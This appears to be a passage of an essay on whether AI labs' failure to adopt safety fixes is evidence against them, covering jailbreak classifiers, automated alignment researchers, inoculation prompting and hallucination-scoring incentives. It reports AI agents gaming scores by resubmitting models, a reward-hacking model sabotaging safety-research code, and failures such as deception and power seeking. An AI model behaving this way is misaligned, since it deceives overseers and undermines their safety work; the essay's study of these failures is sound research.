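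It is hard to say how many labs filter in this way, or how thoroughly. On the transparency index's 34 questions about data, computing power and other inputs to training, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored three points or fewer. European law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that OpenAI, Google and xAI were among the leading developers that had not done so by March. Outsiders therefore have too little information to conclude that these companies do no filtering.

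### A cost that fell

Anthropic's classifiers are the clearest example of a fix whose cost has changed. These are separate programs that read a conversation and block it if the user appears to be seeking dangerous help, such as with chemical weapons. They are meant to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training.

An early prototype held up well against people trying to break it, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) announced an improved version that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23 per cent more computing power, an increase the company called moderate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote that these drawbacks had made the system less viable to deploy, and described how they reduced them. They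 all work at Anthropic, so the figures are the company's own.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate checks on question and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier screens everything, larger one checks suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
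| Probe screens everything, larger classifier checks suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The first change made the system harder to fool but 50% more expensive. The savings came from no longer checking every conversation equally closely. In the third system, a small classifier read everything and passed about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. Newer models and more efficient software also cut costs.

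The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the chatbot's model already produces while writing its answer. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When they ran the new system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of that traffic for a closer look. People paid to attack the system found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt than in the previous generation, so the reduction in computation did not come from weaker protection.

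The paper reports a fortyfold saving relative to the expensive second system in the table. Relative to the previous generation, the saving is about 29-fold. If the previous generation still added 23 per cent to computing costs, the new one would add about 0.8 per cent (23 divided by 29). Anthropic gives a figure of about 1 per cent.

The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the starting point. The rate fell by almost nine-tenths from the 0.38 per cent that Anthropic published in 2025, which would mean 3,300 fewer refusals per million requests. It fell by only about a third from the table's figure for the previous generation, 0.073 per cent. A proposer who used the higher starting rate without saying so would overstate the improvement.

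Other labs have designed similar systems. Cunningham and colleagues describe systems at OpenAI in which a fast classifier sends only conversations on a sensitive topic, such as biology, to a more expensive check. Classifier safeguards are therefore no longer neglected at the largest labs, although a smaller developer might still have good reason to hesitate to adopt them.

Suppose such a developer spends $100 million a year on running its models and thinks blocking jailbreaks is worth $5 million a year to it. It would be right to do without the classifiers if they added 23 per cent, or $23 million, to that spending, but right to use them if they added 1 per cent, or $1 million. The decision can change even if the company's values and competence stay the same.

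Not adopting a fix can therefore be correct at first and become a mistake when the price falls, so any inference from non-adoption has to account for when the price fell. The cheaper classifiers became public in January 2026. A developer that still lacked them in October had gone without the cheaper version for at most nine months, and its decisions in 2025 are evidence only about the expensive one.

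## Measuring how thoroughly anyone has searched for fixes

Classifiers came to need little compute because a team at Anthropic kept working on them. The adoption inference depends on somebody working on every other failure too, and on those people soon finding any easy fix. An outsider can check this by counting the people who look for fixes and seeing what someone finds by searching much harder than usual.

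### How many people work on AI safety

Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) that about 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety, and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. He listed the safety organisations he could find and estimated the staff of each. Technical staff had grown by about 21 per cent a year, and at that rate there would be roughly 730 in 2026. No reliable count of the whole field for 2026 seems to exist.

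This method misses people who work on safety at universities and companies that don't describe themselves as safety organisations. Some of the figures for individual organisations are also low. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is listed with 10 people, but one of its researchers put the number closer to 18.

A more recent figure covers only four companies. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg reported it in a March 2026 column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The labs would not give her staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees.

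Glass.ai, using a broad definition that included temporary fellows and bug-bounty hunters, counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, compared with McAleese's figure of 40 technical staff. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Mint's columnist that the estimates were too low, but none supplied a better one. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its main teams. If so, any headcount would be misleading.

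The other 10,600 or so employees include lawyers and salespeople, so the labs have fewer than 28 capability researchers for every safety researcher. Still, OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, which is five times McAleese's estimate for all of technical AI safety.

Many of those 600 people are not looking for fixes either. METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute, which together have about 100 technical staff on McAleese's list, mostly test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Others study how models work internally. Suppose 30 people in the world design training methods to reduce flattery, and each has a 2 per cent chance of testing a particular idea in a given year. The chance that at least one tests it that year is then 45 per cent. With 300 people, it would be above 99 per cent. Both figures are probably too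 high, because people do not choose their projects independently.

The number of people looking for safety fixes is growing. Organisers of AI safety fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete one in 2026, although the field is short of senior researchers to supervise them.

### Adding more searchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) reports the results of using AI agents to look for fixes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner worked with Anthropic on the study, and the agents were copies of its model Claude Opus 4.8.

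The agents tackled ten failures, one at a time. For each, the researchers picked an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. Four other agents surveyed the published research, then five copies of Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the survey and the results so far, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. A monitor checked the code and rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model or used the test questions. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions.

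Chen and colleagues measured progress as the share of the remaining headroom that a method closed:

headroom closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

Here 1 is a perfect score. If a model answers honestly 60 per cent of the time before training and 90 per cent afterwards, it has closed 0.3/0.4, or 75 per cent, of the headroom. A model that improves from 20 per cent to 50 per cent also gains 30 points, but closes only 0.3/0.8, or about 38 per cent, of the headroom.

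They combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product. A method that closes 60, 60 and 10 per cent of the headroom therefore scores 33 per cent, although the ordinary average is 43. A method that improves two benchmarks and leaves the third unchanged scores zero.

All ten failures became less common:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed by the best method | Hours until the agents beat the best human idea |
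|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% | 0.0 |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when pressed | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% | No human ideas |
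| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% | No human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% | No human ideas |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

Sycophancy, the technical name for the flattery in earlier examples, improved least, even though the agents tried 221 methods on it.

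For every failure, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not seen. The researchers tried one of the leading methods for each failure on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and it worked there too. Tests with Petri, a program that holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, showed improvement in nearly every case. But when the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, which is a reason to test any proposed fix on several benchmarks.

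For comparison, 28 human researchers, given up to eight hours each, submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. For each of the seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

The agents were also much cheaper, at about $4 an hour each, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, not counting the graphics processors, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working for eight hours. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would still cost less than $1,000.

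Thirty further runs that started from the human ideas did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. In 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent), the monitoring caught an agent breaking the rules, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues excluded those attempts.

### Mostly published ideas, tested many times

The agents found few new ideas. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used a technique published in 2023, which trains a model on its own answers from cases where it did not give in to the user. For power seeking, 95 per cent trained the model to prefer good answers over bad ones, another standard technique.

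The best human idea and the best agent method for reducing deception were nearly the same. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, answers plain questions correctly but may contradict itself if the user offers to tip it for a different answer. Both methods asked the plain question first, then trained the model to give the same answer under pressure. The human proposal focused on the questions where the model changed its answer. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model learned to correct false statements without contradicting everything it was told.

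These results suggest that too little testing had been done. A published paper makes an idea available to everyone, but someone still has to try dozens of versions on a particular model and discard the ones that fail. This shortage affects the second step, testing, in the earlier estimate of the adoption probability.

### How far the agents' lead can be trusted

The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents saw each method's score and tried again. This is a large advantage in a task that depends on small adjustments, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They also note that researchers at frontier labs might have had better ideas, with more time and resources to develop them.

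Picking the best of about 150 attempts also inflates the agents' score. If all 150 methods were equally good and luck typically moved each score up or down by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above the true value. Luck cannot explain a result of 82 per cent, but it could change the outcome when scores are close.

Anthropic's announcement of the study makes the difference between the agents and the humans look larger than it was. It says the agents closed 85 per cent of the headroom on deception, against 20 per cent for the humans. The first number averages the best results from several runs, while the second averages all six human ideas, including the weak ones. The announcement also says the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. That method closed 82 per cent of the headroom, so the best human idea must have closed about 68 per cent,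 after at most a day's work and no feedback.

The average of 6.4 hours should also be read with care, because on three of the seven failures no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check that the model had kept its general abilities. On reward hacking, the agents therefore won with their first valid method. On the other four failures, they took 8.6 hours on average.

The human ideas that failed give a sceptic some support. The only fix a person proposed for power seeking closed 23 per cent of the headroom on the safety tests but did too much damage to the model's other abilities. An outsider who had seen only the safety score might have wondered why no lab was using it. Ideas that scored zero are weaker evidence, because an idea got that score if it left just one benchmark unimproved.

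The agents' methods also made the model worse at following instructions. This was true for all ten failures, and the drop was 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including deception and jailbreaks. A developer selling a chatbot would probably reject a fix that made it that much worse at doing what customers ask. The check for such side effects tested general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, but it rejected a method only if the changed model's margin of error on one of these tests lay wholly below the original's. A score could therefore fall by about 11 to 13 points before the check rejected the method. The agents also learned after each attempt whether a method had passed, so unlike the humans, they could keep adjusting it until it did.

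### What small models show about frontier labs

Finding unused improvements in a 2-billion-parameter model does not show that frontier labs have missed improvements in their own models. The researchers chose models with room to improve, and the labs' commercial models received far more safety training than these small ones.

A second experiment in the same study came closer to a commercial setting. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model than Opus 4.8, tried to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's safety training. It tested more than 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the headroom in Petri's conversations. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72 per cent.

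The experiment came close to matching Anthropic's existing process with 2,400 examples, which suggests that much safety training could be cheaper. But the existing process still did better, so the experiment did not find an improvement that Anthropic had missed in its finished product. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing directly for the Petri score, which makes that score less trustworthy here than in the main study. The released model's training also covers many problems besides these ten. As with the weak-to-strong study, results from small models are poor evidence of what a lab has left undone.

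Both experiments were also limited to failures that could already be measured, because the agents needed a measure to improve against. The researchers did not check whether the gains would survive long training on other tasks, which commercial models often go through.

So the study gives more reason to think that a good fix remains untested, mainly for small models and failures that are easy to measure. But Anthropic released the software for running the agents, and a university group could afford a search that costs under $1,000 in model fees. If researchers run such searches on a failure for a year and a simple fix still isn't in use, lack of testing will be a less plausible explanation.

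### Two cheap ideas that researchers tested late

Inoculation prompting is a fix that sounds counterproductive. Suppose some of a coding model's training examples contain cheating, such as programs written to pass the tests without solving the problem. The developer gives those examples an added instruction to cheat. The model then learns to cheat when asked, and is less likely to cheat when the instruction is absent.

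Two teams published the method in October 2025. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it in four settings and found that it reduced the bad behaviour without much loss of the skills they wanted to teach. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on replies written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, with an added instruction to speak Spanish. Without that instruction, the trained model replied in English but still in capitals. The instruction had accounted for the Spanish during training, so only the capitals became the model's default.

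A month later, Anthropic tried the technique in a more realistic setting. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks from the company's real training process. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, including sabotaging code for safety research. Changing one line of the instructions to say that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic said it had begun using the technique to train Claude.

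The main clue to the method had been public since February 2025, when Betley, Tan and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* that a model trained to write insecure code could become hostile in ordinary conversation. The hostility did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. The researchers had included this version as a control, to find out what caused the problem. The method appeared as a general fix eight months later, and a frontier lab reported using it about a month after that.

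The second idea is to train models on text in which AI systems behave well. Models learn from a large amount of writing about machines that lie or turn on people, and they may come to imitate that behavior. In a March 2025 essay, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this worry and suggested remedies, including giving more weight to positive examples.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues published a controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* in January 2026. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied how much text about good or bad AI behaviour was in each model's training data. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45 per cent to 9 per cent, and those about badly behaved AI increased it. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

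The ten months between the essay and the experiment are not surprising, since training models from scratch costs more than changing a line of instructions. Labs disclose so little about their training data that it is hard to tell how far they have adopted the idea.

These two delays probably understate how long good ideas usually go untested. Both ideas are well known because somebody tested them and they worked. An equally good idea that nobody has tested has no delay to measure yet. The starting dates are also debatable, because developers could have tried either method years before anyone wrote down the argument for it.

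### Delays where money was plentiful

Low rewards may be only part of the reason safety research is slow. Researchers were also slow to make two older discoveries about how to make models more capable, even though the rewards were large.

In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question made models much better at reasoning. On one set of arithmetic problems, the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. OpenAI had released the original GPT-3 two years earlier, and anyone with access could have typed the phrase. But the improvement may have been available for less than two years, because that result came from a newer version that was better at following instructions.

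The other discovery concerned how to divide computing power between model size and training text. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised that someone with ten times more computing power should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times more text. Labs built very large models on this basis. In March 2022, after training more than 400 models, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the model and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, with about the same amount of computing power.

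The labs had spent millions of dollars on individual training runs in the meantime, so they had a strong financial reason to look for the error. But finding it required hundreds of expensive experiments, which few organisations could afford. Testing the step-by-step phrase required no such budget, yet nobody published a test of it for a long time.

Both examples are famous because the delay was embarrassing, so they don't show how long a typical improvement takes. They also date from before AI agents could run experiments, and a comparable oversight might not last as long now. But they show that a large reward and capable searchers don't guarantee a quick discovery. If a safety fix has been public for only a few months, the fact that no lab uses it is weak evidence against it, even if labs would profit from it.

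Even if agents searched so thoroughly that somebody was certain to have noticed and properly tested every good fix, the earlier estimate of the adoption probability would rise only from about 0.10 to 0.28. The smallest remaining factor is the chance that adoption benefits whoever makes the decision.

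## What academic machine learning rewards

Before a lab can gain from a fix, somebody has to think of it and show that it works. University researchers do much of that work, and they have to choose projects they can publish, pay for and run on the computers they have. Someone who says "if this worked, there would be a paper on it" is making an adoption inference about academia. To judge that inference, you need to know whether a researcher would have had good enough reason to write the paper.

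### Citations and prestige

In Yudkowsky's toy model of academia, every project needs one researcher and one grantmaker. Researchers want citations, or mentions in other people's papers, which help them get permanent jobs. He supposes that somebody will almost certainly take up any visible project that yields at least 2 citations per workday, such as 80 citations for 40 days' work. The field's average might be only 10 citations per year.

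Suppose first that grantmakers care only about doing good. A project that would add 1,000 years of healthy life per dollar can still go undone if it would earn researchers too few citations. But a single researcher who cares more about lives than citations will take it on, and a second will take the next best project, which might add 500 years per dollar.

Yudkowsky then supposes that grantmakers want prestige, which he measures in a joke unit, the microHawking. If some grantmaker will always pay $50,000 to associate itself with Stephen Hawking, grantmakers as a group will take anything that offers 20 microHawkings per dollar. Here are four imaginary projects of equal value to society:

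| Citations per workday | MicroHawkings per dollar | What the project needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | Nothing more: somebody will do it |
| 0.5 | 30 | One altruistic researcher |
| 3 | 5 | One altruistic grantmaker |
| 0.5 | 5 | Both, and they have to find each other |

If one project in five has a suitable altruistic researcher and one in five has a suitable altruistic grantmaker, only about one in 25 has both. Altruists can therefore make up for one broken part of the system much more easily than for two.

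Yudkowsky assumes, without evidence, that grantmakers seek prestige. He also admits that academia matches researchers with money less efficiently than a stock market matches buyers with sellers, so some projects that pass both tests will also go undone.

Economists have studied the researchers' half of the model more formally. In *A theory of citations*, Olszewski (2018) analysed a field in which everyone tries to maximise citations, and found that researchers put too much effort into popular topics. This excess is likely to be greater where researchers are about equally good at every topic. That may be true of machine learning, where the same programming skills serve many subjects, though Olszewski proved his result for a hypothetical field rather than measuring a real one.

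### Why chatbots guess

Machine learning rewards benchmark scores as well as citations. Those scores can discourage safety improvements, such as a fix for hallucination, in which a model confidently states a plausible falsehood.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

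They trace part of the problem to the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Such a model can also serve as a judge of statements, if you count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − v/e − δ.

The misjudgement rate is how often this judge is wrong about an even mix of valid statements and random errors. There are v possible valid statements and e possible erroneous ones, and δ is small if the model's probabilities are realistic on average. The judge does little better than chance on birthdays that never appeared in the training text, so the bound on errors is high. A related result for facts that follow no pattern implies that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20 per cent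 of birthdays wrong.

Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but most benchmarks discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better. With a penalty of L points, guessing is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50 per cent for a penalty of 1, 75 per cent for a penalty of 3, and 90 per cent for a penalty of 9.

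Over a whole test the difference can be large. Imagine two models that are certain of 60 answers out of 100 and have a 20 per cent chance on each of the others:

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | 36 |
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks used in popular public rankings of models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an honest refusal could still score lower than an answer containing a falsehood.

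"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding more tests for hallucination will not solve the problem. One extra test can stop a chatbot from opening every reply with "Certainly", because dropping the word does not lower its other scores. But a chatbot that says "I don't know" instead of guessing scores lower on almost every benchmark in common use.

### The price of being first to stop guessing

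The peer-reviewed version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes an experiment on this conflict. The researchers gave four commercial models the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They then added a simple check in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it found its answers inconsistent.

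| Model | Right before | Right with the check | Wrong before | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The wrong-answer figures are calculated from the published scores, so rounding could move them by a point. The check removed about two-thirds of the errors from each of three models and a third from Claude, but all four also gave fewer right answers. It also takes more compute, since each question needs two answers and a comparison.

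If one developer adopts the check and its rivals don't, its model's score falls on a leaderboard that counts right answers, in Gemini's case from 71 to 61. The developer can't change the leaderboard's rules. It could publish a score that penalises errors, but customers would have nothing to compare it with unless rivals did the same. A benchmark's maintainers have a reason to keep the rules as they are, because changing them would make new scores impossible to compare with old ones. A university researcher who invents such a check has to submit a paper that reports lower accuracy.

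Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing questions but stating the penalty for errors in each one, so that the model can decide whether a guess is worthwhile. With a stated penalty of 1, all four models scored higher with the check than without it. They also scored slightly higher when they were told that errors carried no penalty, but this shows only that answering twice helps, because in that condition the model picked the better of its two answers and did not abstain.

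This situation resembles Craigslist more than the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the main leaderboards penalised errors, a developer whose models went back to guessing would drop in the rankings, so the better arrangement would sustain itself. One influential leaderboard might be enough to start the change.

The pressure to guess is also weaker than the theory suggests. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every SimpleQA question and got more than three-quarters wrong. The company later released GPT-5-mini, which often abstained, even though its accuracy was slightly lower. Kalai and two of his three co-authors worked at OpenAI when they first published the argument, and blaming the tests is convenient for a company that trains models to do well on them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says accuracy-only scores dominate model cards as well as leaderboards. Developers write their own model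 cards, so they could at least change what those report.

### What changed after the paper

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. In AI, the change came from Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that ranks models. On November 16, ten weeks after Kalai and colleagues released their paper, it launched a benchmark of 6,000 questions called AA-Omniscience. The main score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores refusals. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which describes the benchmark, cites Kalai and colleagues on the problem of rewarding guesses.

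At the launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a score of 13, although The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that it gave wrong answers to 88 per cent of the questions it did not get right, the same hallucination rate as its predecessor. Gemini answered 54 per cent of all the questions correctly and about 40 per cent wrongly, and declined only about 6 per cent. If it had declined every question it got wrong, it would have scored 54.

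Artificial Analysis also added AA-Omniscience to its general Intelligence Index. Version 4.0 lists it alongside Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining. In version 5.0, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 per cent of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5 per cent.

That scoring still doesn't reward guessing. Suppose a model is certain to get half the answers right and has a 20 per cent chance on each of the rest. If it guesses on the rest, its accuracy is 60 per cent and it avoids no hallucinations, so it earns 6 of the 15 points. If it abstains on them, it earns 10 points, 5 for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination.

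Google's later models have much lower hallucination rates. In the latest results from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, and Gemini 4 Carbon is second at 11 per cent. The comparison with 88 per cent is rough, because the benchmark has since moved to version 1.1 and a model can also get a low rate by refusing to answer too often. The timing is consistent with Google responding to the new scoring, but customer complaints could have had the same effect. Either way, Google made a large change less than a year after a prominent ranking began to penalise errors, without waiting for older benchmarks to change.

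### How much research is about safety

If researchers follow rewards, the number of papers on safety should give some idea of what academia rewards. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks scientific publishing, found about 45,000 articles on AI safety published between 2018 and 2023. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, that was about 2 per cent of all AI research, even though the annual output of safety articles had grown by 312 per cent. ETO used a broad definition of AI safety and trained a program to apply it. The count leaves out private research and articles published only in Chinese.

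*How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives newer figures for three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It used an AI model to classify all 55,794 papers they had accepted since 2019, based on titles and abstracts, and found that 4.2 per cent were safety research. The share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. The conferences accept only 20 to 30 per cent of submissions, so safety papers can compete for places.

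The two percentages are not comparable. The conference count covers a few selective venues and puts work on truthfulness in a separate category, so a paper on hallucination might not count as safety research. It also omits workshops, preprints and blog posts, where much safety work appears. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a separate community in which young safety researchers train, find funding and publish without going through universities. This may help explain why the conference count includes only nine papers on AI control, research on limiting the damage from a model that works against its developers.

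ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, so a lack of citations doesn't seem to be the obstacle. But an average can hide the problem Yudkowsky describes. A new attack on chatbots may get hundreds of citations while a careful replication of someone else's fix gets three, even when the replication is the paper a lab needs.

### Universities and companies

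Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared six American universities with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. To avoid counting joint papers twice, they divided credit by authorship, so a company with two of a paper's four authors received credit for half the paper.

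Safety made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. Across all papers on generative AI, the companies' averaged 78 citations and the universities' averaged 22. These figures are some evidence against the view that academics do the safety research while companies neglect it.

Company and university papers covered different subjects, however, and company research concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers dealt with the risks of models in use, such as medical errors, misinformation or persuasion. A search for terms such as sycophancy, persuasion and reward hacking found the equivalent of 16 university papers and 6 company papers. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a focus on catastrophic future risks, but counting papers cannot show why researchers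 chose their topics.

The data have large gaps. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so they missed papers that used other words. They excluded system cards and could not see unpublished work. They note that one OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations seems to be missing. OpenAI's total in their data is 17,709 citations, so adding that paper would raise it by almost three-quarters.

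### Who can pay for a test and run it

Charitable funding for safety research depends heavily on one organisation. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 120 accepted safety papers that thank the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and 10 that thank the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. A project that does not appeal to Open Philanthropy therefore has few other sources of charitable funding.

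But most of the field's growth has come from elsewhere. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 were linked to a safety organisation or funder that the survey tracked. The other 84 per cent are evidence against the most pessimistic version of Yudkowsky's model, since their authors apparently did not need an altruistic grantmaker from that list. Ordinary science funding can also support relevant work. Santosh Vempala, the Georgia Tech co-author of the hallucination paper, had a grant from the US National Science Foundation.

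Universities can afford some tests much more easily than others. They can afford to search for fixes to a small open model, as in the study of automated researchers. The consistency check for hallucination needs no training, so anybody with paid access to the models could repeat that experiment. Trying a new training method on a commercial model is harder. Wen and colleagues could do it because they worked with Anthropic.

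Strauss and colleagues point out that companies also keep their post-training data and internal test results private. One way for outside researchers to get access is to work with a lab. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the accepted safety papers but led only 42, which suggests that they often help outsiders. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little joint work between universities and the companies they studied, so such access may be less common in AI research generally.

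### What specialists would work on

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked 53 specialists which research deserved more investment. Each rated some of 105 research areas for importance and tractability (how much progress was likely). *Expert Survey* (2025) multiplied the two ratings to score each area's promise out of 25. An area rated 5 for importance and 2 for tractability gets 10, while one rated 4 for both gets 16.

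Specialists ranked forecasting what future models will be able to do as the most promising area, and six of their top ten involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. Leading conferences have published little of this work. Of the 2,328 safety papers they have accepted since 2019, 657 were about interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and only 55, about 2 per cent, were about testing for dangerous capabilities. This is partly because organisations such as METR often publish their tests as reports rather than conference papers.

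The survey measures opinion, and its 53 respondents each rated only part of a long list, so it cannot settle small differences in rank. Its score for promise leaves out how many people already work on an area, so a high score does not show that the area is neglected. Eight areas rated as highly important scored poorly on tractability, which the survey defined as progress within two years on a budget of $10 million. A fix in one of those areas may be missing simply because it is too hard to produce on that budget.

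### Failures that academics take up quickly

Academics respond quickly when a failure is easy to measure and easy to write a paper about. Within about two months of the hallucination paper, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeated its argument about scoring, though rather carelessly. It cited work from 2023 for a claim about benchmarks that include Humanity's Last Exam, which came out in 2025. By January, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) had tested a training method that gives a model some reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

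For failures like this, the absence of a published fix is fairly strong evidence. In the earlier estimate of the adoption probability, a good fix had a 0.7 chance of being noticed and then a 0.5 chance of being tested properly. For a popular, measurable failure that researchers can study in small models, 0.95 and 0.8 might be more reasonable, which makes the chance of a successful test 0.76. If researchers publish every successful test and useless fixes never pass one, finding no paper lowers a 30 per cent chance that the fix works to about 9 per cent.

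If researchers can test a fix only in a lab's own post-training, the chance that anyone has tested it properly might be 10 per cent. Finding no paper then lowers the 30 per cent estimate only to about 28 per cent.

A published fix can still go unused. By 2023, researchers had found so many ways to reduce hallucination that they were writing surveys of them, but the leading models still guessed at answers in 2025.

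## What a frontier lab gains or loses by adopting a fix

A published fix reaches users only if someone at a lab decides to build it in. The earlier estimate of the adoption probability used a 50% chance that adopting the fix benefits whoever makes that decision. For a particular failure, you can usually make a more accurate estimate by finding out who suffers from it and whether they would blame the model.

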